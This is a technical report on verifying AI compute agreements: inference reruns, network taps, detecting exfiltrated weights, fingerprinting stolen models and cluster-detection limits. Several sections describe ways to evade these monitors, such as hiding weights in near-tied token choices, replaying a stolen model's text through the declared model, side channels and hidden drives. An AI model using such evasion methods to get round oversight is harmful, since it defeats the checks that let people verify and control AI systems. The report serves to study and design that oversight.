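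A mismatch in the rerun doesn't prove cheating, because a hardware fault or a mistake in the logged settings could also cause it. The check won't deter operators who can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but the agreement will collapse if verifiers treat every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya's draft calls for both sides to agree on an investigation procedure in advance but doesn't specify one.

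Much of a data center's traffic, such as file transfers, maintenance logins and status reports, isn't written by a model, so an operator could log a stolen model's answers as a file download. The draft would require the operator to explain almost all outgoing data by what came in earlier, which would include showing where that file came from. Cankaya asks readers how feasible this is, and nobody seems to have tested it on a real data center's traffic.

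### What people have built

The Oxford paper and the MIRI draft describe a complete system, but only some of its parts exist.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Network taps that send hashes | Design, plus a software simulation that ran at 39 megabits per second |
| Device that removes hidden signals from traffic | Researchers have built one from a network switch, but it wasn't designed for two sides that distrust each other |
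| Reruns that tolerate small differences | Working public software, tested on models with up to 32 billion parameters |
| Exact reruns on a different type of hardware | Working for one model with 4 billion parameters |
| Sealed room for checking records | Specified only |
| Wiping a server's memory | First experiments |
| Accounting for all chip time | Unpublished research |

The taps look more achievable than the simulation's speed suggests. A data center with 100,000 H100-class chips might send out 40 gigabytes per second, about 8,000 times what the simulation handled. But commercial taps already run at up to 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second per link, and Germany's stock exchange uses dozens of them to record trading.

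Storage is affordable too. The Oxford design assumes that 100,000 chips generate 200 million tokens a second and that each token takes up 200 bytes with its formatting. A year of this output comes to 1,260 petabytes, which would fit on 45,000 large hard drives costing about €22.5 million. The chips would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices. The storage estimate is deliberately high, since compression and less wasteful formatting would greatly reduce the space needed.

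### Why a rerun can give a different answer

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

AI chips keep more digits than this, but they also split long sums into pieces and add the pieces in parallel. How they split a sum depends on the type of chip, the software version and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. The batch size on a busy server changes from moment to moment. In mixture-of-experts models, other requests in the batch can also affect which experts process a token.

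These differences usually affect only the last digits. But if two possible next tokens have almost the same score, rounding can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model, given the same input 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 distinct answers.

### Tests that allow for rounding

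Language models don't always choose the token with the highest score. To vary the answers, the software normally adds a random number to each token's score:

total = score + temperature × random number

The model outputs the token with the highest total. Temperature is a setting that controls how much the random numbers affect this choice. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. If the operator commits to its seeds in advance, the verifier can reproduce the random numbers exactly. Only rounding can then cause a difference if the operator is honest.

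Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR test measures how far the recorded token's total falls below the highest total. The verifier gives the declared model the finished answer and calculates the totals at each position. Suppose "river" has a total of 8.31, "stream" has 8.30 and "lake" has 5.90. If the recorded token is "river", the difference is zero. If it is "stream", the difference is 0.01, which rounding could explain. If it is "lake", the difference is 2.41, which rounding could hardly explain. The verifier caps the largest differences, then averages them all over many tokens.

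The verifier already has the whole answer, so it can process all the tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues say this is often three to five times as fast as generating them. The operator's only extra work during the original run is keeping track of the seeds.

Tests of Token-DiFR covered three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million generated tokens in each of nine setups per model. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest setups. When an operator secretly used 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones, Token-DiFR separated its output from honest output almost perfectly within 300 tokens, at a false-alarm rate of no more than 1%. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. On the 30-billion-parameter model, when the operator and the verifier used different types of chip, the standard version of the test couldn't reliably detect a small change in sampling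 temperature.

The main experiments always used the right model with the wrong settings. A completely different model should be easier to detect than a compressed copy of the right one, because its word choices will differ throughout, but these experiments didn't test this. A lightly fine-tuned copy would be harder to detect, since it might write the same text as the original on most subjects.

Other tests compare activations, the intermediate numbers that a model calculates while producing an answer. TOPLOC, an earlier method that Karvonen and colleagues used for comparison, records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. Their own method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations into a few numbers and detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens. In the hardest comparison, it needed about 7 bytes per token to match the accuracy that TOPLOC reached with 32.

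Activation tests have a serious weakness against a stolen model, because they show only that the declared model could have processed the text. The operator could generate an answer with the stolen model, then run the declared model over the finished text and record those activations, which would pass the check. If the two models were of similar size, this would add perhaps 20% to 33% to the chip time. Token-DiFR blocks this method because the declared model would have generated different words with the committed seed.

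### Tests designed to catch leaking weights

Two related papers use reruns to stop the theft of model weights. In both, an attacker has taken over a company's server and hides the weights in the model's answers to get them out. For example, when two words are almost equally likely, the attacker could choose one to send a 1 and the other to send a 0.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) tests a way to verify inference on four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, the check cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it. In the paper's example, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another. A million checks would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at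 the first rate and 100 at the second.

As with the power meter, false alarms build up when a verifier repeats a test many times. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents a test that avoids this. If the model, the software and the kinds of question stay the same, the test's chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long it runs.

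The test keeps a running score that starts at 1. It checks each answer for a mismatch, a point where the server chose a different token from the rerun even though the rerun's top two tokens weren't nearly tied. Trusted runs show how often honest answers have a mismatch. If 10% do, a simplified version of the test could multiply the score by 2.8 for each answer with a mismatch and by 0.8 for each answer without one. Ten honest answers, one with a mismatch, would lower the score to about 0.38. If half the answers had mismatches, the score would pass the alarm threshold of 200 after about 14 answers. The real test averages seven scores, each with a different definition of a near tie.

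The next table shows the results for leaks within 250 answers. An attacker who knows the seed can hide data only at near ties, where honest mismatches also occur. The last column shows the results for the fastest such leak tested.

| Model | Honest answers with any mismatch | Attacker doesn't know the seed | Attacker knows the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | All caught, typically after 6 answers | All caught |
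| Qwen3-32B | 79% | All caught, typically after 9 | All caught |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | All caught, typically after 10 | 2% caught |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | All caught, typically after 14 | None caught |

The test raised no false alarms in 1,000 simulated streams of honest answers. These streams were resampled from a smaller set of answers, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate tests. Both models with poor results use a mixture-of-experts design, as do most leading models. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that this design caused the poor results.

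They also tested Rinberg and colleagues' classifier, raising an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous. It missed every leak by an attacker who didn't know the seed and raised a false alarm on every honest stream for the same models. But Rinberg and colleagues hadn't specified how to combine results over time, so these errors may be due more to the alarm rule than to the classifier.

The rerun and the calibration on trusted runs would also apply to catching an unauthorized model, but the measured detection rates would not, because a leaking server still runs the right model and changes only a few tokens. An unauthorized model would probably differ much more often, and at points where the permitted model strongly favored one token. In the leak papers, the model's owner wants to catch the attacker and runs the checks itself, whereas an operator with a stolen model would supply the records.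 The three papers are also not fully independent, since Keri Warr of Anthropic co-authored all of them and the two from 2025 share four authors.

### Exact reruns

A verifier could avoid statistical tests by recording enough to reproduce the rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that five facts are enough for most current software: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the operator divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes during normal operation, and recording it takes one number per step.

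When all five stayed the same, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on chips rented from different cloud companies. The exceptions were programs that add numbers in whatever order they arrive, which caused one large model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, to give inconsistent results.

The verifier doesn't need the same type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. It reproduced the calculations of Qwen3-4B exactly, including all 71 million intermediate numbers in one test. It doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, chips from other companies, or training. Cankaya expects the first two to be feasible. Training can be reproduced if the operator uses software that always adds numbers in the same order.

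Rerunning 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each on a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 3.8×10¹⁸ FLOP. Cankaya estimates that three server processors could do this in a day, but that imitating the rounding would take at least ten times as much work. Even 30 processors would be a minor expense for a large data center.

### How many records to check

If the verifier checks a random share *s* of all records, and *k* of the records come from an unauthorized model, the chance that it checks at least one of those *k* is 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ. For example, if the verifier checks 0.1% of records and 10,000 are unauthorized, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%.

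| Unauthorized records | Verifier checks 0.01% | Verifier checks 0.1% | Verifier checks 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 99.995% | over 99.999% |

A stolen model could produce 10,000 records within hours. An average answer is about 600 tokens, according to usage data that Cankaya cites. Sixteen H100s generating 8,600 tokens a second, the high estimate used earlier, would write 10,000 such answers in 12 minutes. At 300 tokens a second, they would take less than six hours. So if every answer passed through the taps, a 0.1% sample would almost certainly include at least one of them on the first day.

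A model with its refusals removed is harder to detect, because it may answer ordinary questions exactly as the original would. Only the answers that differ count toward *k*. Someone who used the model for ten forbidden answers a month would probably go undetected for years.

The verifier can check far fewer than 0.1% of all records. If 16 chips out of 10,000 run a stolen model and produce 0.16% of the answers, about 1,900 random checks give a 95% chance of including at least one of the stolen model's answers. In a data center with 200,000 chips, the same 16 would produce 0.008% of the answers, and the verifier would need about 37,000 checks for the same chance. Both numbers are small compared with the billions of answers such data centers could produce in a day.

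The test may not recognize every unauthorized record it checks. If it recognized only half of them, the 99.995% would fall to 99.3%. False alarms are a bigger problem. With a 1% false-alarm rate, 1,900 checks would produce about 19 false alarms and three real ones. Exact reruns should limit false alarms to those caused by hardware faults and logging errors, which is a strong reason to prefer them.

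### Work that never reaches a tap

The sampling formula applies only to data that crosses a tapped cable. Taps at the edge of a data center are meant to stop a stolen model's results from getting out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* acknowledges that they don't stop anyone from running the model inside. Instructions can still get in, because customers' prompts are free text and the taps don't limit what people hide in them.

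The operator could then hide the stolen model's answers in the permitted model's output, as the weight thief does. The Oxford team estimates that about 0.1 bits per token could still get out with the checks of Rinberg and colleagues in place. If 10,000 chips each generated 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would total 2 megabits per second. One token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes about 18 bits, so a group of 16 H100s running a stolen model at 8,600 tokens a second would need only about 0.15 megabits per second. The hidden channel could therefore carry the output of about 13 such groups. This assumes that the operator controls every answer the data center sends, but a small operation would need only a fraction of them. Exact reruns would prevent most of this leakage.

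Radio signals and fluctuations on the power line could carry data around the taps. Cankaya's draft suggests shielding, filters and jamming, and says that limiting hidden signals to less than a few kilobits per second is much easier than eliminating them. Such a limit is a good defense against stealing weights, because copying 1.1 TB at one kilobit per second would take almost 280 years. But the same channel could carry nearly 5 million tokens of text a day, so the limit may do little to stop someone who only wants a stolen model's answers.

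Limiting bandwidth inside the data center has a similar weakness. Slow links between groups of servers would make it hard to combine them for a large training run, but a model that fits within one group could still run. The draft's enclosures for inference contain a few hundred chips each, and a complete copy of Mistral Large 4 fits on 16.

A monitor can also account for every chip's time. If the declared work would have kept all the chips busy, there was no time left to run a stolen model. Exact reruns can reveal the batch size and the software, and so how hard the chips were working. But some batch sizes produce identical rounding, so a rerun can't always distinguish them.

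Accounting has to be precise to expose a small job. Ruling out 16 hidden chips among 10,000 means accounting for 99.84% of the chip time, but low demand at night may leave thousands of chips idle. An operator could also declare slow software and secretly run a faster version. Hiding an improvement as large as the vLLM update described earlier would free almost a third of the chip time. A rerun would expose the faster software only if that software rounded differently. The agreement could require operators to switch off idle servers, but that wouldn't help with busy chips whose work is underreported.

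The verifier could also check what is in the chips' memory. It would fill all the memory with random data, then ask for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A server secretly storing a stolen model wouldn't have room for all the random data. It could fetch the missing pieces from another server, but that would add one or two millionths of a second, about ten times as long as reading its own memory takes. According to the draft, wiping a group of servers this way would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for storage drives. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun testing memory wipes, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can tell one server's memory from another's.

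After a wipe, the operator would have to load the stolen model again. Loading it through a tapped cable would add a transfer of about a terabyte to the log, which the operator would have to explain, but the taps wouldn't detect a load from a drive hidden inside the enclosure. Flash drives also have spare capacity that ordinary software can't reach, and whether someone could hide data there is an open question.

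Physical inspection therefore has to support all the other methods. The draft calls for continuous monitoring of who enters and which machines they touch, radio and sound sensors, and random equipment inspections. Inspectors could find a hidden drive or an untapped cable, and guards could stop someone from carrying results out. Guards would have a harder time stopping an engineer who had memorized a short answer. The taps also don't reveal extra servers that the operator never connected to them, so inspectors would have to count the machines.

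Cankaya argues that the system doesn't have to be perfect, because an operator who wants to keep cheating secret has to get past every layer every time. This is persuasive for a licensed company that would lose its business if caught, but less so if the cheating is brief or the operator can explain one failure as an accident.

### Checking a model without learning its weights

No company would let a rival government copy its weights to verify them, so the system has to protect the operator too. The taps send out only hashes, but even a hash can reveal a short message. If each hash covered a single token in a standard format, the verifier could calculate the hashes of all 200,000 possible tokens and see which one matched. The Oxford design prevents this by hashing longer stretches of text, and about ten tokens should be enough.

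The operator also has to know that the verifier's tap isn't secretly sending anything else. A glass splitter on the cable gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and compare. The operator's own equipment then resends the hashes on a fixed schedule, in case the tap was hiding a message in their timing, and a second splitter lets the verifier check that nobody changed them. Neither side has to trust the other's chips, but both have to agree that the splitters are plain glass.

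The sealed room is riskier for the operator, because the verifier's computer there has to work with the actual weights. Cankaya's draft proposes putting at least three computers in the room, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They all receive the same data, have only controlled connections to the outside, and can release a verdict only if they agree. The verdict can be as short as a pass or a fail. A computer rigged to disagree could still leak one bit by doing so, so the two sides would limit the number of disagreements.

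A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed room unnecessary. It lets the operator prove mathematically that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the calculation's private numbers. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, a chip could produce about 108 proofs a day, so the 37,000 checks needed to find 16 chips among 200,000 would take about 350 chips a day to prove. A model 100 times as large would need 3,500 chips if the computation grows as Cankaya expects. The proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they don't reproduce an AI chip's rounding exactly, and nobody has yet shown how to do that with a reasonable amount of computation.

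Keeping the weights secret would let a company register a stolen model as its own. Every rerun would then match, because the data center would be running the model on the list. Comparing hashes with those of other companies' models would expose an exact copy, but changing one weight would defeat the comparison. Cankaya's draft suggests that developers register intermediate versions and training data while they train a model, which would give the authority a history to check. A thief who has only the finished weights would have to invent that history. For older models without one, the authority would have to recognize a stolen model some other way, such as by how it answers questions.

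## Can a stolen model be recognized by what it produces?

People who hide a cluster still have to do something with its output. They might sell access to the model through a website, send out text and code it has written, or use it privately to get better at something, such as breaking into computer networks. Other people may notice any of these without knowing that the cluster exists. The website gives a developer the best chance of recognizing its stolen model, because the developer can ask the model questions and compare its answers with the original's.

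### Questioning a suspicious service

Asking a model its name is an unreliable way to identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 models that answered incorrectly. For example, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2 named DeepMind as its developer. These errors probably come from other models' answers in the training data. An operator can also instruct a model to give a false name.

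LLMmap identifies a model from its answers to eight questions, chosen because the answers vary between models but stay similar when the same model is given other instructions and settings. One question is how large the model's training set was. The answers are usually made up, but they tend to differ from model to model. A classifier trained on answers to the eight questions picked the right model out of 42 known versions more than 95% of the time.

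A fine-tuned copy is harder to trace. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested LLMmap by having it rank the possible parents of each of 22 suspect models. LLMmap ranked the right parent first for five of them and in the top three for 11. With so few suspects, the true rate of ranking the right parent first could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%.

An operator could also learn to recognize a fixed set of questions and send them to a different model. *AdaptPrint* (2026) makes this harder by basing its questions on the service's earlier answers, and reports better results than previous methods.

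### How many answers a comparison needs

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of whether two services run the same model. In their experiments, the tester sends 25 prompts to each service and collects an average of ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. That makes 250 answers per service, or at most 12,500 tokens, which is about 9,400 words. The tester then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token:

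difference = average matches within service A + average matches within service B − 2 × average matches between A and B

Suppose two answers from the same service match at 12 positions on average. If an answer from A and one from B also match at 12 on average, the difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If they match at only 8, the difference is 12 + 12 − 2 × 8 = 8. To check whether a difference of 8 could be a coincidence, the tester shuffles the answers between A and B many times and recalculates the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference of 8 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ.

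At that 5% false-alarm rate, the test's typical detection rate for changes such as lower-precision weights was 77.4%. It always detected a completely different model, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar.

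*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used both this test and LLMmap to check resellers of well-known models. One reseller's GPT-5 gave different answers from the official version on two sets of exam questions. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't prove a service is honest, because the test covers only the questions asked.

Failing the test is just as inconclusive for identifying a stolen model. Gao and colleagues detected a difference more than half the time after one round of light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. The test would therefore label both a thief's fine-tuned copy and an innocent company's own model "different". The size of the difference helps a little, since models from the same family tend to be closer. But some companies' versions of Llama were farther from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been.

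### Testing whether one model comes from another

A better test is whether the suspect resembles the stolen model more than unrelated models do. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send all the models the same short, random prompts and compare only the first token of each answer. They avoid prompts such as "To be or not to", because almost any model would continue with "be".

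Suppose the suspect model gives the same token as the stolen model on 560 of 1,000 prompts, and the same token as the closest unrelated model on 450. If the suspect were no closer to the stolen model than to the unrelated one, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a million tests. With 100 prompts and the same percentages, it would occur about 6% of the time. A thousand one-token answers are plenty in this example, but identifying a more heavily modified copy would take more.

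Nikolić and colleagues tested this method on more than 600 models. It found 80% to 90% of the true parent-child pairs, and 90% to 95% of the pairs it flagged were correct. The largest model tested had 4 billion parameters, less than 0.5% of the number in Mistral Large 4, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to disguise a model. Heavy fine-tuning or deliberately altered answers could hide a model's origin. Two unrelated models may also agree unusually often because their developers trained them on similar text.

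### Secret questions planted in advance

A developer can prepare for theft by training its model to give a strange answer to a secret question, such as answering "What did the ninth harbor eat?" with "copper thunder". If an unrelated model had a one in 1,000 chance of answering each such question correctly, it would have a one in a billion chance of answering three correctly. A few questions could therefore provide very strong evidence, unless the thief had found out about them or trained the answers away.

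It is unclear how well planted answers survive fine-tuning. *KinGuard* (2026) tested several methods by fine-tuning the models with adapters on datasets of 6,000 to 52,000 examples. One method, Chain&Hash, stopped working, and another became unreliable. But *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its own planted answers survived similar fine-tuning almost perfectly. Fine-tuning Mistral Large 4 in this way might take only minutes with 16 H100s.

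The results in both papers favor the method each one proposes, so neither is an independent test. KinGuard teaches the model a body of knowledge, which might well be harder to erase than a fixed question and answer. It also kept working when the researchers randomly deleted 10% of the characters in each question, a change that weakened or defeated the other methods. An operator could garble incoming questions in the same way, though this would annoy ordinary customers.

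The table compares the four approaches.

| Method | Answers needed | Reported accuracy | If the thief fine-tunes the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 8 | Over 95% among 42 known versions | Right parent ranked first for 5 of 22 suspects |
| Model Equality Testing | About 250, of up to 50 tokens | Typically detects 77.4% of altered models | The copy counts as a different model |
| Provenance testing | About 1,000 single tokens in the example above | Finds 80% to 90% of true pairs | Works unless the changes are large or deliberately misleading |
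| Planted questions | A few | Very high if the answers survive | Anything from complete loss to almost perfect survival |

### A match without a theft

A service can also give the original model's answers because it secretly forwards customers' questions to that model. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, of doing this with Anthropic's Claude models. According to the report, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anyone who tested the service with one of those requests might have concluded that Moonshot had stolen Claude's weights.

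The original developer can check whether a service is forwarding questions to its model by including a long random phrase in a test question and then searching its own records for it. If the phrase is there, the service forwarded the question. If it isn't, and the answer still matches the model's, someone is probably running a copy elsewhere. The developer may also need to search the records of cloud companies that offer its model.

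### Text and code found elsewhere

Investigators who find only a finished document can't query the model that wrote it. A watermark is meant to help by leaving a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. In a well-known scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens. It then raises the score of every green token, so the model picks green tokens more often. Anyone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the green tokens.

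Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step, and the bonus raises the share of green tokens in the text to 70%. A 200-token passage (about 150 words) would contain about 140 green tokens, compared with about 100 in ordinary text. If investigators flagged every passage with at least 128 green tokens, they would catch about 97% of watermarked passages and wrongly flag about one ordinary passage in 20,000. If someone rewrote the text until only 55% of its tokens were green, investigators would need about 2,500 words for the same accuracy.

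This watermark doesn't help if a thief has the weights, because the software that picks the tokens adds the bonus for green ones, and the thief can run the model with ordinary software that doesn't. A developer could instead train the model itself to prefer green tokens, but the thief could try to remove that preference by fine-tuning. Even a watermark that survived wouldn't prove theft, since text the model writes for paying customers would carry it too.

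Writing style is another possible clue. Pasquini and colleagues cite research finding that families of models differ in their vocabulary and grammar. Style might therefore suggest that a Claude model wrote an email, but not whether the model was stolen or a customer had paid to use it. Identifying a model from a single email is also much harder than identifying one from a service. The comparison test described earlier uses about 9,400 words of answers to known prompts, while a fraudulent email might be 150 words long, written from an unknown prompt and edited by a person. Code could be harder still, because there are often only a few sensible ways to write a line.

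### A sudden gain in ability

If the operator keeps the model's output private, outsiders may see only that a group has become more capable. A hacking group might start breaking into better-protected networks, or an AI company might release a model far better than its last. Stolen weights could explain either change, but so could other causes.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
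| The group's own research | Enough staff and hardware, and earlier versions that show steady progress |
| An open-weight model | Answers that match a model anyone can download |
| Paid or resold access | Requests in a provider's records, and a loss of ability when the provider closes the accounts |
| Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers | Many repetitive requests in a provider's records before the improvement |
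| Stolen weights | Signs of a break-in, or correct answers to planted questions that never reached the provider |

A gain in ability that fits all these explanations equally well doesn't make theft more likely. If investigators thought there was a 1% chance of theft before the gain, they should still think so afterwards. But if a correct answer to a planted question were 1,000 times as likely under theft as under the other explanations, it would raise the chance of theft from 1% to about 91%.

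Skilled hacking has become weaker evidence of who is behind an operation because AI is widely available. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of this, and describes individuals who used ordinary Claude models for attacks that would once have required a skilled team.

Distillation is the hardest of these to distinguish from theft based on the model's answers, because a distilled model is trained to imitate the original. But it has its own weights, and it probably wouldn't correctly answer secret questions that never appeared in its training data.

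### The accusations against Chinese developers

In 2026, Anthropic and the US government accused several Chinese companies of distilling American models. Some officials called this stealing, but the accusations were about using models' answers, not copying their weights.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic identified them from network addresses, payment methods and other details attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, some of those details matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. According to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI had made similar claims about DeepSeek earlier that month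 in a memo to a US House committee. None of the three companies had replied to Anthropic's accusations when TechInformed published its report.

Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that Alibaba hadn't responded. It quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

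The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. A Fortune headline, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026), put the model on a level with Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Within a week, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

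Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had become public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who pointed to the lack of evidence. China's Commerce Ministry made the same argument about timing and said that American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

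The timing is a good argument against Moonshot having built all of K3 from Fable's answers. It doesn't rule out a last round of fine-tuning on those answers, which can take only days, or earlier distillation from older models. Anthropic's September report supports earlier distillation more than it supports Kratsios's claim. It attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, but describes the requests Moonshot relayed as going mostly to Opus, a less advanced model. The only attempt to distill Fable that it describes in detail was by another company, Zhipu.

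The report accuses seven Chinese developers in all. Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek didn't answer a request sent outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Çinli AI şirketlerine ağır suçlama* reports that three US agencies, including the NSA and the FBI, made similar accusations against six companies that week, and that China rejected the accusations.

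Anthropic competes with these companies and supports US export controls, and outsiders can't check its private records. Still, accounts that share payment methods and lead back to named employees are much better evidence than a resemblance between two models. The records are weaker evidence of how much the accused companies gained, which, as 林 points out, depends on how much the outside training data contributed to their models' performance.

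### Crimes that leave no record with the developer

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out autonomous cyberattacks. The company could investigate because the group had used its service, which left records. According to Anthropic's September report, such records showed that a group linked to Russian espionage had AI agents that rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it. Anthropic also found more than 20 organizations in the group's plans and attacks.

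If the group had run a stolen model on its own chips, Anthropic would have had no prompts to read and no accounts to close. Investigators could still have collected the group's emails and malware from its victims, but they would have had to infer everything else from that evidence or learn it from [intelligence sources](#).

The same is true of fraud. Anthropic found a Chinese company that used Claude to pose as more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, sending about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. That is only about two messages a second, which 16 H100s could probably handle. If the company had used a stolen model, its apps, websites and payments would still have been visible, but its victims couldn't have told which model was writing to them.

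### Why a match doesn't reveal the location

If a service answers planted questions correctly and isn't forwarding them to an authorized copy of the model, someone is almost certainly running a stolen copy. This could justify a criminal investigation or a search by intelligence agencies, but it wouldn't reveal where the cluster is, since the service's internet address may belong to a rented computer that passes questions on to it.

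Timing the answers doesn't help much in locating the cluster either. A large model often takes at least a tenth of a second to begin its answer, and in that time a signal could travel 10,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back. The tester could therefore conclude only that the cluster was in the same half of the world.

A developer could learn a little more by planting a different secret question in each stored copy of its weights. A correct answer would show which copy the thief took, and perhaps which office or data center it came from, but not where the stolen model is running.

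## At what cluster size does detection fail?

Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection limit at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. They expect a search to find most clusters of at least that size if nobody is hiding them, but far fewer of the smaller ones. If an operator is actively hiding a cluster, they think a search couldn't rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one of 100,000 would be difficult.

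Enforcing an AI agreement involves three jobs: checking what declared chips do, keeping new chips in monitored buildings, and finding chips that are already hidden. As clusters shrink, the search for hidden chips will probably fail first. If a verifier can't tell what declared chips are doing, it can have them switched off, and if tracking of new chips breaks down, governments can halt production. Neither remedy works on chips that are already in a building nobody knows about.

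The table gives their ratings for three ways of searching.

| Method | Operator hiding the cluster? | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | No | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Satellites | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft | No | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Aircraft | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
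| Electricity records | No | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| Electricity records | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

They expect documents, sales records and informants to be partly effective even at 100 when nobody is hiding the cluster.

These ratings are mostly judgments. Only the satellite limit is backed by a published test, the small trial of Clymer's classifier. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one such study can show that detection is possible at 10,000 but not that it is impossible at 5,000. Their short summary, *Is a pause enforceable?*, says only that the limit is "probably" at roughly 10,000.

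Scher and colleagues made similar ratings and largely agree about physical methods. For checks by foreign governments, they rate satellites as very useful at 10,000 chips, somewhat useful at 1,000 and no use at 100. But they rate supply-chain tracking and whistleblowers as very useful down to 16 chips. They don't test these ratings, and they rate both methods as only somewhat useful at 16 chips for a government searching its own territory. The rating may be higher for foreign inspectors just because they have few other sources, which would make it weak evidence of how many clusters they would find.

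The proposed treaty text allows 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but the proposal's timetable allows longer for the smallest of these. Governments would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, but would have about two years for those between 16 and 100. Under the proposal's assumptions, 16 chips need about 73 days for a training run of 10²³ FLOP, so a cluster just over the threshold could finish several runs before governments expected to find it.

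### The limits in proposed agreements

Some proposals limit a cluster's speed, measured in FLOP per second. At the H100's 16-bit speed, a limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second equals about 101 H100s. The next table gives the H100 equivalents of the limits that Koopmanschap and Barten collected from the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

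| Proposal | Rule for clusters above the limit | Limit | H100-equivalents | Power | Compared with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Registration and monitoring | 16 H100s | 16 | 0.02 MW | 625 times smaller |
| *A Narrow Path* | License | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 101 | 0.1 MW | 100 times smaller |
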